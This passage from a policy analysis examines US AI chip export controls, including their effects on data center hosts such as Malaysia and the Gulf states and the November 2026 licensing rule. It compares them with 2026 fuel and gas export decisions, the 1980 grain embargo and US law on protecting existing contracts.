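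McGillivray and Stam (2004) found that a change of leader in a nondemocratic country made sanctions more likely to end, whereas a change of leader in a democracy had no clear effect. Chip controls don't fit this pattern very well, since several quick reversals followed the change of US president in 2025, while China's leader stayed the same.

These results may not apply to the chip controls, because the controls are meant to deny China a capability and China can't end them by meeting a demand. If the controls work, the United States has a reason to continue them. CoCom, the Cold War export committee, operated for more than four decades and closed only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Controls of this kind can also become pointless, as the computer limits of the 1990s did, if the technology moves on or the target learns to make the goods itself.

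That suggests chip controls should outlast ordinary sanctions unless the target finds something to trade. People often decide whether a control was meant as leverage or for security after seeing whether the government traded it away, so the distinction is a poor guide to which controls will last. BIS restricted the H20 in April 2025 because of the risk that China would use it in supercomputers, and three months later Lutnick described the decision to license it as part of the deal over rare earth magnets.

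## Countries that host data centers built on controlled chips

China can respond to chip controls by withholding rare earths. Malaysia and Saudi Arabia have no comparable leverage, yet both have encouraged data center projects that would be worth far less without American chips. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021.

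### What a host commits before the chips arrive

Chips are among the last things installed in a new data center. The developer first buys land and applies for a grid connection, which can take years where power is short. The utility may build a substation for the site in return for a long-term commitment to buy electricity. Construction often takes another 18 to 24 months. Banks lend for it largely on the basis of leases already signed by tenants who expected to get chips.

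Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a 100-megawatt data center and borrows $700 million of that for ten years at 7%. Repayments come to about $100 million a year. Tenants supply their own chips and pay $130 per kilowatt per month, or $156 million a year when the building is full. If a Chinese company rents 60% of the space and has to leave, rent falls to $62 million a year and no longer covers the repayments.

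The developer could look for other tenants, but a hall wired and cooled for AI racks costs far more than one built for ordinary servers. The host government also has a stake, because it may have granted tax breaks and set aside power and water that other industries wanted. These commitments depend on a particular export rule as well as on the chips. A developer that expected to need a license for every shipment might have built a smaller data center or none.

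### The AI Diffusion Rule

From 2023 the United States required licenses to export its most powerful chips to more than 40 countries, including the Gulf states. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended the requirement to the whole world, with exceptions that varied by country. It also added a control on the weights (the trained numerical parameters) of certain advanced closed-weight models.

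| Group | Members | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Top tier | The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan | Almost unlimited purchases, subject to certifications |
| Middle tier | Most of the world, including the Gulf states, Malaysia, Singapore, India, Brazil, Poland and Switzerland | A national cap, with exceptions |
| Bottom tier | Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau | Presumption of denial |

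The cap for each middle-tier country was 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027, or about 49,000 H100s. A government that signed a security agreement with the United States could double its cap. Small orders did not count toward the cap. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* puts the limit for such orders at 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year, or about 1,700 H100s.

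Large cloud companies could get around the cap by accepting security conditions. A company headquartered in the top tier could apply once for permission to build almost anywhere, as long as it kept at least 75% of its AI computing power in top-tier countries and no more than 7% in any single middle-tier country. A middle-tier company that met the conditions could buy the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s over two years. Malaysia could therefore have hosted far more than 49,000 H100s, but mostly in data centers whose owners had met the US government's conditions.

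Nvidia and Oracle attacked the rule before it was published. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in February 2025 that it would push middle-tier countries toward Chinese suppliers. The European Commission objected that the rule put ten EU members in the top tier and seventeen in the middle, and argued that Europe was a good customer and posed no security risk. Anthropic, which develops AI models and rents large amounts of computing power, wanted to keep the rule and lower the limit for small orders, because smugglers could split a large purchase into many small ones.

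The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had given companies 120 days to prepare for most of the rule. In May 2025, shortly before that period ended and while President Trump was in Riyadh, BIS announced it would not enforce the rule and promised a replacement. It said the rule had burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status."

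The November 2026 replacement removed the worldwide license requirement and the control on model weights. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. BIS restored the older list of countries that need licenses and added five countries to it.

The timing was unlucky for some hosts. Malaysia had no license requirement before 2025, faced a cap that never took effect, and then had no limit that BIS was enforcing. A Malaysian developer that broke ground the day after the May 2025 announcement and built for 18 months would have finished less than a week before the new license requirement. But the developer would have had some warning, because Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that the Commerce Department had drafted restrictions on chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand.

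### Chips for the Gulf

During the same trip, Trump announced AI agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) that promised far more chips than the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed without special authorization. Reuters reported that the preliminary terms would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, and the rest to American companies with data centers in the UAE. If all 500,000 were Nvidia's GB300s, one year's supply would have 38 times the computing power allowed over three years under the rule's national cap.

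The UAE planned a campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use 5 gigawatts. OpenAI, Oracle and others agreed to take part in the first gigawatt, with 200 megawatts due in 2026. In return, the UAE promised to tighten its own rules against diversion and to finance American data centers at least as large as those it built at home. To get American technology, G42 had removed Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese companies before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

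In Saudi Arabia, the main buyer is Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Its first order was for 18,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, and it planned to buy several hundred thousand more over five years. In November 2025, Humain raised the plan to as many as 600,000 Nvidia chips and announced a 500-megawatt data center with Elon Musk's xAI.

Approvals came much more slowly than the announcements. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2025 that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was holding back licenses until the UAE settled its promised investments in the United States. On November 19, 2025, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. That was about a third of G42's yearly share under the preliminary terms and 6% of Humain's larger plan.

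These approvals are upper limits, and deliveries can fall far below such limits, as they did under the H200 licenses for China. Microsoft gave a firmer count for its data centers in the UAE. It said in November 2025 that it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 A100s there under licenses from the Biden administration and had new licenses for the equivalent of 60,400 more, to be filled with GB300s. Measured in TPP, the new licenses cover about 5,000 GB300s, or 1% of the 500,000 a year in the preliminary terms.

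The Gulf states still need licenses under the November 2026 rule because they are on the older list that BIS restored. Washington can therefore check each stage of the Gulf projects before approving the next. A campus planned to grow for years also depends on many later decisions, some of them by administrations that did not sign the agreements.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) contains two license requirements for data centers. One applies worldwide and requires an exporter to get a license if it knows that a data center will use the chips to give a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. BIS will review these applications case by case.

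The other requirement covers advanced chips sent to or transferred within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. It excludes chips going to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, provided the exporter reports the sale.

The table applies the two requirements to a few new shipments. Each customer rents more than the threshold.

| Owner and site | Customer | License for the location? | License for the customer? |
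|---|---|---|---|
| American company in Malaysia | Japanese carmaker | No, but the exporter reports it | No |
| American company in Malaysia | Chinese AI developer | No, but the exporter reports it | Yes |
| Singaporean company in Malaysia | Japanese carmaker | Yes | No |
| Singaporean company in Malaysia | Chinese AI developer | Yes | Yes |
| French company in Germany | Chinese AI developer | No | Yes |

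A data center can also come under the rule after its chips arrive, if it starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold. Its owner or operator then needs a license, even if uninvolved in the original export. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid the requirement because, according to Morrison Foerster, the control applies however small the server's share of American content.

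BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems," the software that chooses which products or videos a user sees. This exemption could matter a great deal to ByteDance, which owns TikTok. It may be hard to apply, since the same chip can switch from ranking videos to training a language model within a day.

The threshold of 12 million TPP applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones. BIS counts sites as linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two sites that each rent 7 million TPP to Chinese companies therefore exceed the threshold only if they are linked. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

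Splitting work across unlinked sites may be an easy way to avoid the rule. A Chinese company that rented 11 million TPP from each of ten unrelated operators would have the equivalent of almost 6,900 H100s. Slow connections between the sites would make it hard to train one large model across them, but the company could use each site to answer users' requests.

The 90-day transition period for data centers that already serve Chinese companies ends around February 17, 2027. Operators must obtain a license by then, so even those that apply early could miss the deadline if BIS is slow. The stated penalty is "future export restrictions," which should matter more to operators that want to expand than to those that already have all the chips they need.

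The 30-day savings clause does not protect a server that a customer has ordered but the factory has not yet shipped.

### How many chips reach the threshold

Dividing 12 million by a chip's TPP gives the number of chips a data center can rent to Chinese companies before it needs a license. The figures for newer Nvidia chips use Nvidia's published 4-bit speeds, excluding those for sparse calculations.

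| Chip | TPP | Chips at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 16,000 | 750 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| Nvidia B300, used in GB300 systems | 60,000 | 200 |
| Nvidia Rubin, at its training speed | 140,000 | 86 |
| Nvidia Rubin, at its inference speed | 200,000 | 60 |

Nvidia sells its newest chips in racks of 72. Three racks of B300s exceed the threshold. A single rack of Rubin chips comes to 10.1 million TPP at the training speed and 14.4 million at the inference speed, so whether one needs a license depends on which speed BIS counts.

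The threshold is a small amount of computing power by industry standards. Two hundred B300s, roughly enough to reach it, draw about 400 kilowatts, less than half a percent of the power of a 100-megawatt data center. In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal described a typical deal, in which the Indonesian telecom company Indosat bought about 2,300 Blackwell chips to serve a Shanghai AI company. At 36,000 TPP each, the chips total about seven times the threshold.

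But a tenant just under the threshold can still do useful work. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which compute about as fast as H100s. That run would take about five months on 750 H100s. The rule therefore allows Chinese companies to rent enough chips to train a model like V3. Leading developers now use much more computing power than DeepSeek did, so the rule makes it much harder to rent enough to train a model like theirs.

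The threshold will also apply to smaller customers as chips improve. In a few years, new products have already reduced the number of top chips it allows from 750 to fewer than 100. If BIS leaves the threshold unchanged, the rule will tighten by itself, much as the computer limits of the 1990s did until the government raised them.

### Why these five countries

BIS gave one reason for choosing the five countries, a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion." *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) attributes that finding to Lutnick.

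Trade statistics offer some support for it, at least in Southeast Asia. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China, according to Nanos and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis. Taiwan records a server's first destination, while China records where it was made, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in China's figures. The servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, far more than ordinary ones.

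Nanos and colleagues put the value at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 for an eight-chip server, that would be about 220,000 chips, more than twice the number of H200s that Nvidia appears to have sold to China under license. The estimate is rough because the customs category also includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. SemiAnalysis sells data on the chip market and has argued for years that smuggling is extensive, so it has a stake in the conclusion. The analysts also believe the United States is the largest source of re-exported chips.

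### The first commercial effects

Suppliers reacted before the rule took effect. Free Press Journal's *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To 4 South-East Asian Countries* (2026) reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Nanos and colleagues trace the news to the South Korean outlet Chosun Biz and add that Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers in the region that the companies could not ship servers they had already ordered.

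Banks had reportedly put loans for related projects on hold, and data center operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips. These accounts are second-hand and give no totals, but they are plausible, because a bank that lent against a lease to a Chinese AI company has reason to pause and check whether the tenant can stay.

The rule covers transfers within the five countries, so a Malaysian operator needs a license to sell its chips to another Malaysian company, but not to an American-owned one. Sellers in these countries will therefore have fewer buyers than before, and American cloud companies may be able to buy chips, and perhaps whole data centers, at a discount.

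Investors expected local companies to suffer. Shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian contractor that builds electrical infrastructure for data centers, fell as much as 19% during trading on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). An intraday drop is stronger evidence of alarm than of lasting damage, but it shows that the risk extends to firms that don't handle chips.

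It is too early to separate the effects of the rule from those of suppliers' caution. Nvidia had just lost its chief executive amid questions about smuggling, so it had a strong reason to stop shipments that might embarrass it. The New York Fed study found that American suppliers also pulled back from lawful Chinese customers after Entity List additions. If BIS grants licenses quickly in early 2027, shipments to non-American companies could resume and most of the loss would be temporary.

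### How the host governments responded

Malaysia's government chose to comply. On November 18, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked Washington for clarification on the licensing requirements and on services to third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) adds that the government would notify 117 approved data center projects once the United States officially communicated its requirements.

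The next day, a deputy minister promised a review of past chip shipments for illegal re-exports, with help from customs (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). The United States had been pressing Malaysia on this for some time. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to send American AI chips onward from its territory.

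By December 1 the government's tone was firmer. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere. This is nearly the reverse of the rule's location requirement, which exempts American companies and applies to everyone else. Even if Anwar welcomes Chinese or Singaporean investors, Nvidia still needs a license to ship to them. He also stressed Malaysia's interest in American investment in its semiconductor industry, which gives him a reason to avoid a serious dispute.

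Singapore responded more quietly and was reviewing the rule in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). It has less land and power for large data centers than Malaysia, but many of the companies that own or finance data centers across the region have their headquarters there. A license requirement in Malaysia and Indonesia may matter as much to these companies as one in Singapore.

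The effect on Thailand and Brazil depends largely on the exemption for recommender systems. TikTok has announced investments of $8.8 billion in Thailand and more than $35 billion in a Brazilian data center complex. If those sites mostly run TikTok's video recommendations, the customer-based requirement may not apply to that work, but the location requirement still would, because TikTok's parent company is Chinese. Indonesia has more at stake in deals like Indosat's, in which a local company buys the chips and rents them to a Chinese AI developer.

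### Leverage over hosts, and its limits

So far the hosts have behaved as though they depend heavily on Washington. Malaysia began checking its own trade records within days, and G42 gave up Chinese partners to secure American ones. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion also risk penalties including import restrictions, tighter chip licensing and a lower status in the US export control system. A government with 117 approved data center projects has a strong reason to avoid those penalties, because unfinished buildings are worth little without chips.

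Those who worry about the longer term argue that a host can comply and still learn from the experience. Since January 2025, Malaysia has faced a cap, a promise to drop the cap, and then a license requirement that took effect three days after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed it. The next developer will demand a higher return for that risk or want a supplier whose government changes the rules less often. BIS officials also describe the United States as committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology," which is harder to achieve if foreign buyers expect sudden restrictions.

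Huawei is the hosts' main alternative to US chips, but it isn't yet a good one. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips by 2026, and her office withdrew the statement within about a day. BIS had warned the week before that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate US export controls. Huawei also can't make enough chips for China, so it has few to spare for host countries.

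The case for leverage is therefore stronger on present evidence, at least for the next couple of years. It would weaken if Chinese factories began to produce more chips than China needs. A host that had paid for a half-empty data center in 2026 would then probably be among the first foreign customers, and the switching model suggests it might not switch back.

Hosts can also keep using American technology and replace Chinese and local tenants with American ones. The rule encourages this because an American-owned data center in Malaysia needs no license for its location. American tenants would fill the buildings and protect the loans, but more of the profit would go to American cloud companies, and the host would depend on a few of them as well as on BIS.

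That shift could also make the rule last. American cloud companies would gain privileged access to five growing markets and would lose that advantage if BIS dropped the license requirement for everyone else. They can lobby in Washington, where a Malaysian developer has little influence except through its government. The same companies may want to weaken the requirement that depends on who the customer is, since it stops them from renting large numbers of chips abroad to Chinese developers without a license.

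## Fuel, gas and grain: when governments spared contracts and dependent partners

In 2026, some governments dropped or narrowed limits on energy exports, while others cut off foreign customers. Australia ran short of fuel that year but had some bargaining power, because several of the countries that refine its petrol also buy its gas. Malaysia is in a weaker position on chips because it has little it could withhold from the United States.

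The crisis began at the end of February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the passage out of the Persian Gulf that had carried about a fifth of the world's oil and gas. Asian refineries ran short of crude, and their customers worried that governments would keep the remaining fuel at home.

### Singapore's promise to Australia

Australia uses about a million barrels of petroleum products a day and imported 84% of them in 2025, according to Gas Processing News' *Australia, Singapore leaders pledge closer energy ties to tackle global supply shock*. It has two refineries, down from eight in 2005. Argus Media's *Australia promises no gas tax on existing LNG contracts* (2026) reports that the country held 33 days' supply of diesel on April 21.

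About 26% of Australia's imported fuel comes from Singapore. That is roughly 220,000 barrels a day, or 18% of the capacity of Singapore's three refineries. In return, Australia supplies about a third of Singapore's liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas chilled into a liquid so that ships can carry it. Singapore generates nearly all its electricity from gas.

In April, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, ruled out restricting fuel exports. SBS's *Singapore says it won't restrict fuel to Australia* quotes him as saying Singapore had not needed to "even in the darkest days of COVID." He and Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, planned to put their commitments into a legally binding protocol to their countries' free trade agreement. Australia had already obtained assurances from Japan and South Korea, according to the South China Morning Post's *Australia receives fuel export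 guarantees from Singapore, Japan*.

The two countries signed the protocol on July 27, but its wording is weak. CNA's *Singapore, Australia sign protocol for trade of essential supplies* (2026) reports that they "commit to endeavour not to adopt or maintain export restrictions" on agreed goods, so a government that imposed a ban could still argue that it had tried to avoid one. *Singapore, Australia expand essential supplies pact, sign landmark carbon storage agreement* (Wong, 2026) reports that the protocol had not entered into force by November 24, when the two countries signed a broader memorandum that also covers semiconductors. The memorandum can't help Australia get American AI chips if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) forbids the sale.

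The leaders presented their agreement as support for open trade, but Singapore also had commercial reasons to keep exporting. Its refineries make far more fuel than its six million people can use, so a ban would have left them with unsold stock and damaged Singapore's position as Asia's oil trading hub. Australian gas was another reason, but it probably mattered less, because Lawrence Wong said Singapore had no plans to curb exports at all, and most of its fuel customers don't supply it with gas.

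His promise covered only government restrictions. Singapore's refineries had already cut output because crude oil could not get through the strait.

### Australia's gas reservation

On December 22, 2025, two months before the war, the Australian government said it would make LNG exporters reserve some gas for the home market. In May 2026, it set the amount at the equivalent of 20% of their exports, to be supplied to Australian buyers from July 2027 (King, Bowen and Ayres, *Albanese Government to secure Australian gas for Australian users*). The scheme would respect export contracts made before the December announcement.

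Suppose an exporter can produce 8 million tonnes a year and has promised 7 million to foreign buyers under old contracts. It would owe Australian buyers 20% of 7 million, or 1.4 million tonnes, but would have only 1 million left. If it could not get more gas elsewhere, it could ask ministers to reduce its obligation by 0.4 million. DCCEEW and DISR's *Domestic Gas Reservation Scheme Draft Design Framework* (2026), from the two government departments in charge, excludes extensions and changes agreed after the cutoff from this protection, so an exporter can't avoid the scheme by adding ten years to an old contract.

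Albanese also promised on April 29 not to tax gas exports already under contract. Campaigners had called for a 25% export tax. Argus Media reports that he wanted to protect trade links with Asia and the foreign investment Australia needed, and that Western Australia's premier and other politicians close to the resources industry had opposed the tax.

In Australia, King and her fellow ministers openly acknowledged reciprocity, writing that gas exports were "critically important to the assurances we have received" on petrol, diesel and fertilizer. But reciprocity can't be the original reason for sparing existing contracts, because the government had decided to apply the scheme only to new ones before the fuel crisis began. It more likely explains why ministers kept that exemption when gas prices soared. About 40% of Japan's LNG comes from Australia, according to AFP's *Australia to force gas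 giants to reserve fuel for domestic use* (2026), so breaking existing contracts would have hurt one of the countries Australia was asking for fuel.

Industry pressure explains much of what happened next. In September the government changed the requirement to "up to" 20% and delayed it until January 2028 (Xinhua, *Australian gov't softens, delays proposal for domestic gas reserve*, 2026). Officially, the delay was meant "to align with industry contracting cycles" (King, Bowen and Ayres, *Securing more affordable gas for Australians*, 2026). In October, after lobbying by the gas industry, the government agreed to limit the resources minister's power to change each exporter's share, according to The Queenslander's *Gas lobby gets its wish as Labor changes reserve scheme* (2026). In November it exempted Western Australia, which has its own 15% reservation.

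Australia's Parliament passed the law on November 27. Western Australia accounts for about two-thirds of the country's LNG exports, according to The Straits Times' *Australian Parliament passes government plan to reserve 20% of LNG* (2026), so the national scheme can reserve at most a fifth of the remaining third, or about 7% of the total. MacroBusiness' *Gas reservation arrives, FFS* (2026) reports that the law kept the protection for old contracts.

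The exemption protects contracts but not the investments behind them. State-owned Korea Gas Corporation holds 15% of an LNG project in Queensland that it helped finance when no such rule existed. It called the draft "undoubtedly disappointing," according to the law firm Gadens' *The new domestic gas reservation scheme*. The three Queensland projects together cost more than $70 billion, and they must keep drilling new wells to maintain output. When the old contracts expire, part of the projects' gas will go to Australian buyers, probably at a lower price.

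The exemption can also favor some exporters over others. In *Press conference announcing the gas reservation scheme* (2026), a journalist pointed out that an exporter whose gas was all under contract would escape an obligation its rivals had to meet. Madeleine King, the Minister for Resources, replied that nobody was exempt and that the government would work out the details with each company.

### The diesel ban that Washington dropped

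The United States came close to banning diesel exports in September 2026. The average price of diesel reached $6.52 a gallon, up $2.83 in a year, and farm-state Republicans demanded a ban before the November elections. The administration was preparing a 90-day ban, according to Lefebvre, Hill and Waldman (2026) in *‘Dammit, something has to happen’*.

Lefebvre and Bikales (2026) reported in *'All hands on deck'* that oil companies had been lobbying against export limits since at least August, with support from some White House officials. Their best argument was that refineries can't easily cut diesel output without making less of other fuels. For example, a refinery might turn 100,000 barrels of crude a day into 45,000 barrels of gasoline and 30,000 of diesel, and export 6,000 barrels of the diesel. If it could no longer export those 6,000 barrels, and couldn't store them or sell them at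 home, it would have to process a fifth less crude, which would cut its gasoline output to 36,000 barrels.

The actual effect would be smaller, because refineries can adjust their mix of products a little and cheaper diesel would attract more American buyers. Still, a ban meant to please truckers and farmers could have raised prices for most other drivers. The industry also warned that allies would buy from China and Russia instead (Nogueras Ramos, 2026, *Trump’s proposed diesel exports ban could hurt Texas refineries*). Nvidia similarly argues that chip export controls send buyers to Huawei.

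On October 2, President Trump ruled out the ban, saying "we were never going to do it." The same day, the Group of Seven (G7) agreed to release 100 million barrels of oil and fuel from emergency stocks, starting with diesel. The Prime Minister of Canada's *G7 Leaders’ statement on global energy security and market stability* (2026) also reaffirms a commitment to "refrain from export restrictions on energy and energy products between G7 countries."

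Trump's denial is hard to reconcile with reports that officials were working out the legal process for a ban. He may have used the threat to get European governments to release diesel. Fortune's *After threatening to ban U.S. exports of diesel fuel* (2026) quotes an energy researcher who thought the European release could lower American prices by 25 to 50 cents a gallon, because Europe would need less American diesel. If so, Trump got part of what a ban was supposed to achieve without the damage to refineries.

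The harm to American refineries and drivers seems to have been a bigger obstacle than the G7 pledge. The pledge covers only trade among members, and much American diesel goes to Latin America, so the United States could have kept the pledge and still cut off Mexico or Brazil. Existing contracts played no visible part in the debate.

### Russia and China restricted exports

Russia banned gasoline exports after Ukrainian strikes on its refineries caused a nationwide fuel shortage. In July it extended the ban to the end of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Russia to extend gasoline export ban until year-end* (2026). It also barred producers from exporting diesel until October 31, and a broader ban on fuel exports runs until January 31, 2027, according to Enerdata's *Russia extends diesel export ban for direct producers amid global supply concerns* (2026). Deputy Prime Minister Alexander Novak said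 diesel exports would resume once the home market recovered, so that refineries would not have to cut output. The concern about refinery cuts that helped stop an American ban therefore also affects when Russia's diesel ban will end.

China acted mainly as a precaution. It restricted exports of gasoline, diesel and jet fuel in mid-March to protect supplies at home and eased the limits in mid-July (Ammon News, *China's September refined fuel exports surge amid Iran war*, 2026). In early October its refiners stopped exporting again, and state-owned PetroChina canceled some gasoline shipments (Baystreet.ca, *China Halts Fuel Exports Until Further Notice*). The halt lasted a week. Beijing then approved 3.7 million tonnes of exports for October (Murray, *China Approves 3.7 Million Metric Tons for October*, 2026).

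Even so, China kept supplying its closest dependents. Hong Kong and Macau received 643,712 tonnes of Chinese fuel in June, 4% more than a year earlier, although China's total fuel exports had fallen sharply, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *China’s June Refined Oil Product Exports Improve from May Amid Export Curbs* (2026). AsiaOne's *China eases controls on fuel exports for a second month, sources say* (2026) reports that the August limit of 2.7 million tonnes applied only to other destinations.

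Russia differed from Singapore and the United States mainly because it had a physical shortage at home. It also had less goodwill to lose, since the G7 countries had already imposed sanctions on it. China uses most of the fuel it refines, so it loses relatively little when exports fall, whereas Singapore's refineries depend on exports. Beijing also sets export quotas for its refiners, many of them state-owned, and can tighten the quotas without a new law or a public dispute with the industry.

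China's fuel exports recovered quickly, reaching 4.41 million tonnes of gasoline, diesel and jet fuel in September, well above the 2025 monthly average of 3 million. Chinese diesel is interchangeable with diesel from elsewhere, so a buyer that has found another supplier can switch back with its next order. In the switching model used earlier for chips, both switching costs are close to zero, and the trade can return as soon as the rule changes.

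### A biased set of cases

This comparison includes Singapore, Australia and the United States only because their governments held back from restricting exports, so they aren't evidence of how often contracts or mutual dependence prevent restrictions. In the first half of 2022, when food prices soared after Russia invaded Ukraine, more than 30 governments restricted exports of food or fertilizer. A fair estimate would have to count every government that seriously considered a restriction, including those that dropped the idea privately, and no such count exists for 2026.

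The cases show that contracts are rarely the only reason for restraint. Only Australia wrote protection for old contracts into its rules, and it also wanted foreign investment and fuel from its gas customers. The US government seriously considered banning diesel exports even though exporters had customers waiting.

### The grain embargo of 1980

The energy restrictions of 2026 were meant to keep fuel at home. The American grain embargo on the Soviet Union was closer in purpose to chip controls, because it was meant to hurt a rival, and American farmers had plenty of grain to sell.

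After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter stopped most grain sales to the Soviet Union on January 4, 1980. The United States had authorized sales of 25 million tonnes for the year ending that September. Carter canceled 17 million and allowed the other 8 million, because the United States had promised in a 1975 agreement with the Soviet Union not to restrict sales up to that amount. The US government offered to take over the canceled private contracts, which spared grain traders much of the loss.

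The table shows where the Soviet Union got its grain, in millions of tonnes, for years ending in June. Some columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Supplier | 1979 | 1980 | 1981 | 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 15 | 8 | 15 |
| Argentina | 1 | 5 | 11 | 13 |
| Canada | 2 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| Others | Under 1 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 15 | 30 | 34 | 46 |

The 1980 figure for the United States is high because much of that grain had left before the embargo. In the first full year under the embargo, American sales fell by about half, but total Soviet imports still rose. Argentina had refused to join and sold the Soviet Union grain at a premium. Some of Argentina's usual customers bought American grain instead, so the embargo mostly changed who sold to whom. In the first months, however, the Soviet Union could not replace all the missing grain and had less feed for its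 livestock.

Ronald Reagan promised during the 1980 campaign to end the embargo. He lifted it on April 24, 1981, after 476 days, mainly because it was unpopular with American farmers. Soviet troops stayed in Afghanistan until 1989, so the embargo ended without achieving its aim.

American grain sales to the Soviet Union recovered in volume but not in share. The United States had supplied about three-quarters of Soviet grain imports before the embargo, but supplied only about a third in the year to June 1982 and 40% three years later, even though Soviet purchases had more than tripled since 1979. By then Argentina and Canada had long-term agreements with Moscow. To win back business, the United States signed a new agreement in 1983 that raised the guaranteed amount to 12 million tonnes a year. Grain from different suppliers is as interchangeable as diesel, so the lower share probably reflects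 distrust of the United States more than any cost of switching back.

### How Congress protected contracts

Farm groups wanted assurance that no President would do this again, especially since the 1973 soybean embargo had also cut into existing contracts. In 1981, Congress required the government to compensate farmers if it singled out agricultural exports for a national security or foreign policy embargo. A law signed in January 1983 protected farm export contracts made before a President announced a restriction, if they called for delivery within 270 days of the restriction taking effect.

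The 1983 law makes a large exception by letting the President restrict farm exports during a declared national emergency. Presidents now declare emergencies routinely as a basis for sanctions, and dozens are in effect at any time. If courts read the exception literally, it could apply almost always, though a court might read it more narrowly.

Congress extended contract sanctity beyond agriculture in 1985, partly because Reagan had broken European companies' contracts in the dispute over the Soviet gas pipeline. The President could no longer use foreign policy controls to interrupt existing contracts unless he certified to Congress that a breach of the peace directly threatened American strategic interests and that interrupting the contracts would help. Any such interruption had to end when the threat did. The rule did not cover national security controls, which fell under a separate section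 of the law.

### Do existing chip contracts have any protection?

Current US export law does not protect existing contracts from new controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 repealed nearly all of the older statute, including its 1985 contract sanctity provision, which it did not replace. The chip rules have no equivalent to the "contract sanctity dates" that BIS's regulations still set for a few older controls, such as some on chemical exports. BIS reviews license applications for contracts made before those dates under the earlier policy.

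The 1985 provision might not have helped chip companies. BIS officially bases its main chip controls on "regional stability," which counted as a foreign policy reason under the old law, so an exporter could have argued that the provision applied. But the government also describes the controls as necessary for national security, and it could have avoided the provision by issuing them on that basis.

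BIS gives some protection to shipments already under way but generally none to unfilled orders. The savings clause in the November 2026 rule follows that pattern. When BIS restricted the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia had to stop deliveries to customers who had already placed orders.

A buyer usually can't recover much from the seller. American sales law generally excuses a seller that fails to deliver because it is following a government order in good faith, and large supply contracts often include a clause to that effect. The buyer may get back any money it has paid but not the profit it expected from using the chips.

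Compensation from the US government is also unlikely. During the First World War, the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output, including steel that the Omnia Commercial Company had a contract to buy below the market price. The Supreme Court ruled in 1923 that the government owed Omnia nothing, because it had frustrated the contract without taking it. A chip buyer's claim would probably be weaker still, since a ban leaves the chips with the seller.

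### What carries over to chips

Sparing contracts conflicts with the purpose of chip controls, which is to keep computing power from a rival. If the United States honored a Chinese company's contract for restricted chips, the control would fail for every chip delivered. Most fuel restrictions don't have this conflict. When Australia honors a gas contract, for example, it gives up some gas that its own factories could have used.

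Sparing existing contracts would also weaken a chip ban for longer than a fuel ban. Australia had 33 days of diesel in April, so a supplier that kept deliveries going for another month could still have left the country short soon afterward. Chips keep working for years. If they had the same protection as farm exports, a seller could keep filling existing contracts for 270 days after a ban. At 500,000 chips a year, it would deliver about 370,000 in that time. If owners retired 10% of those chips each year, about 270,000 would still be running three years later.

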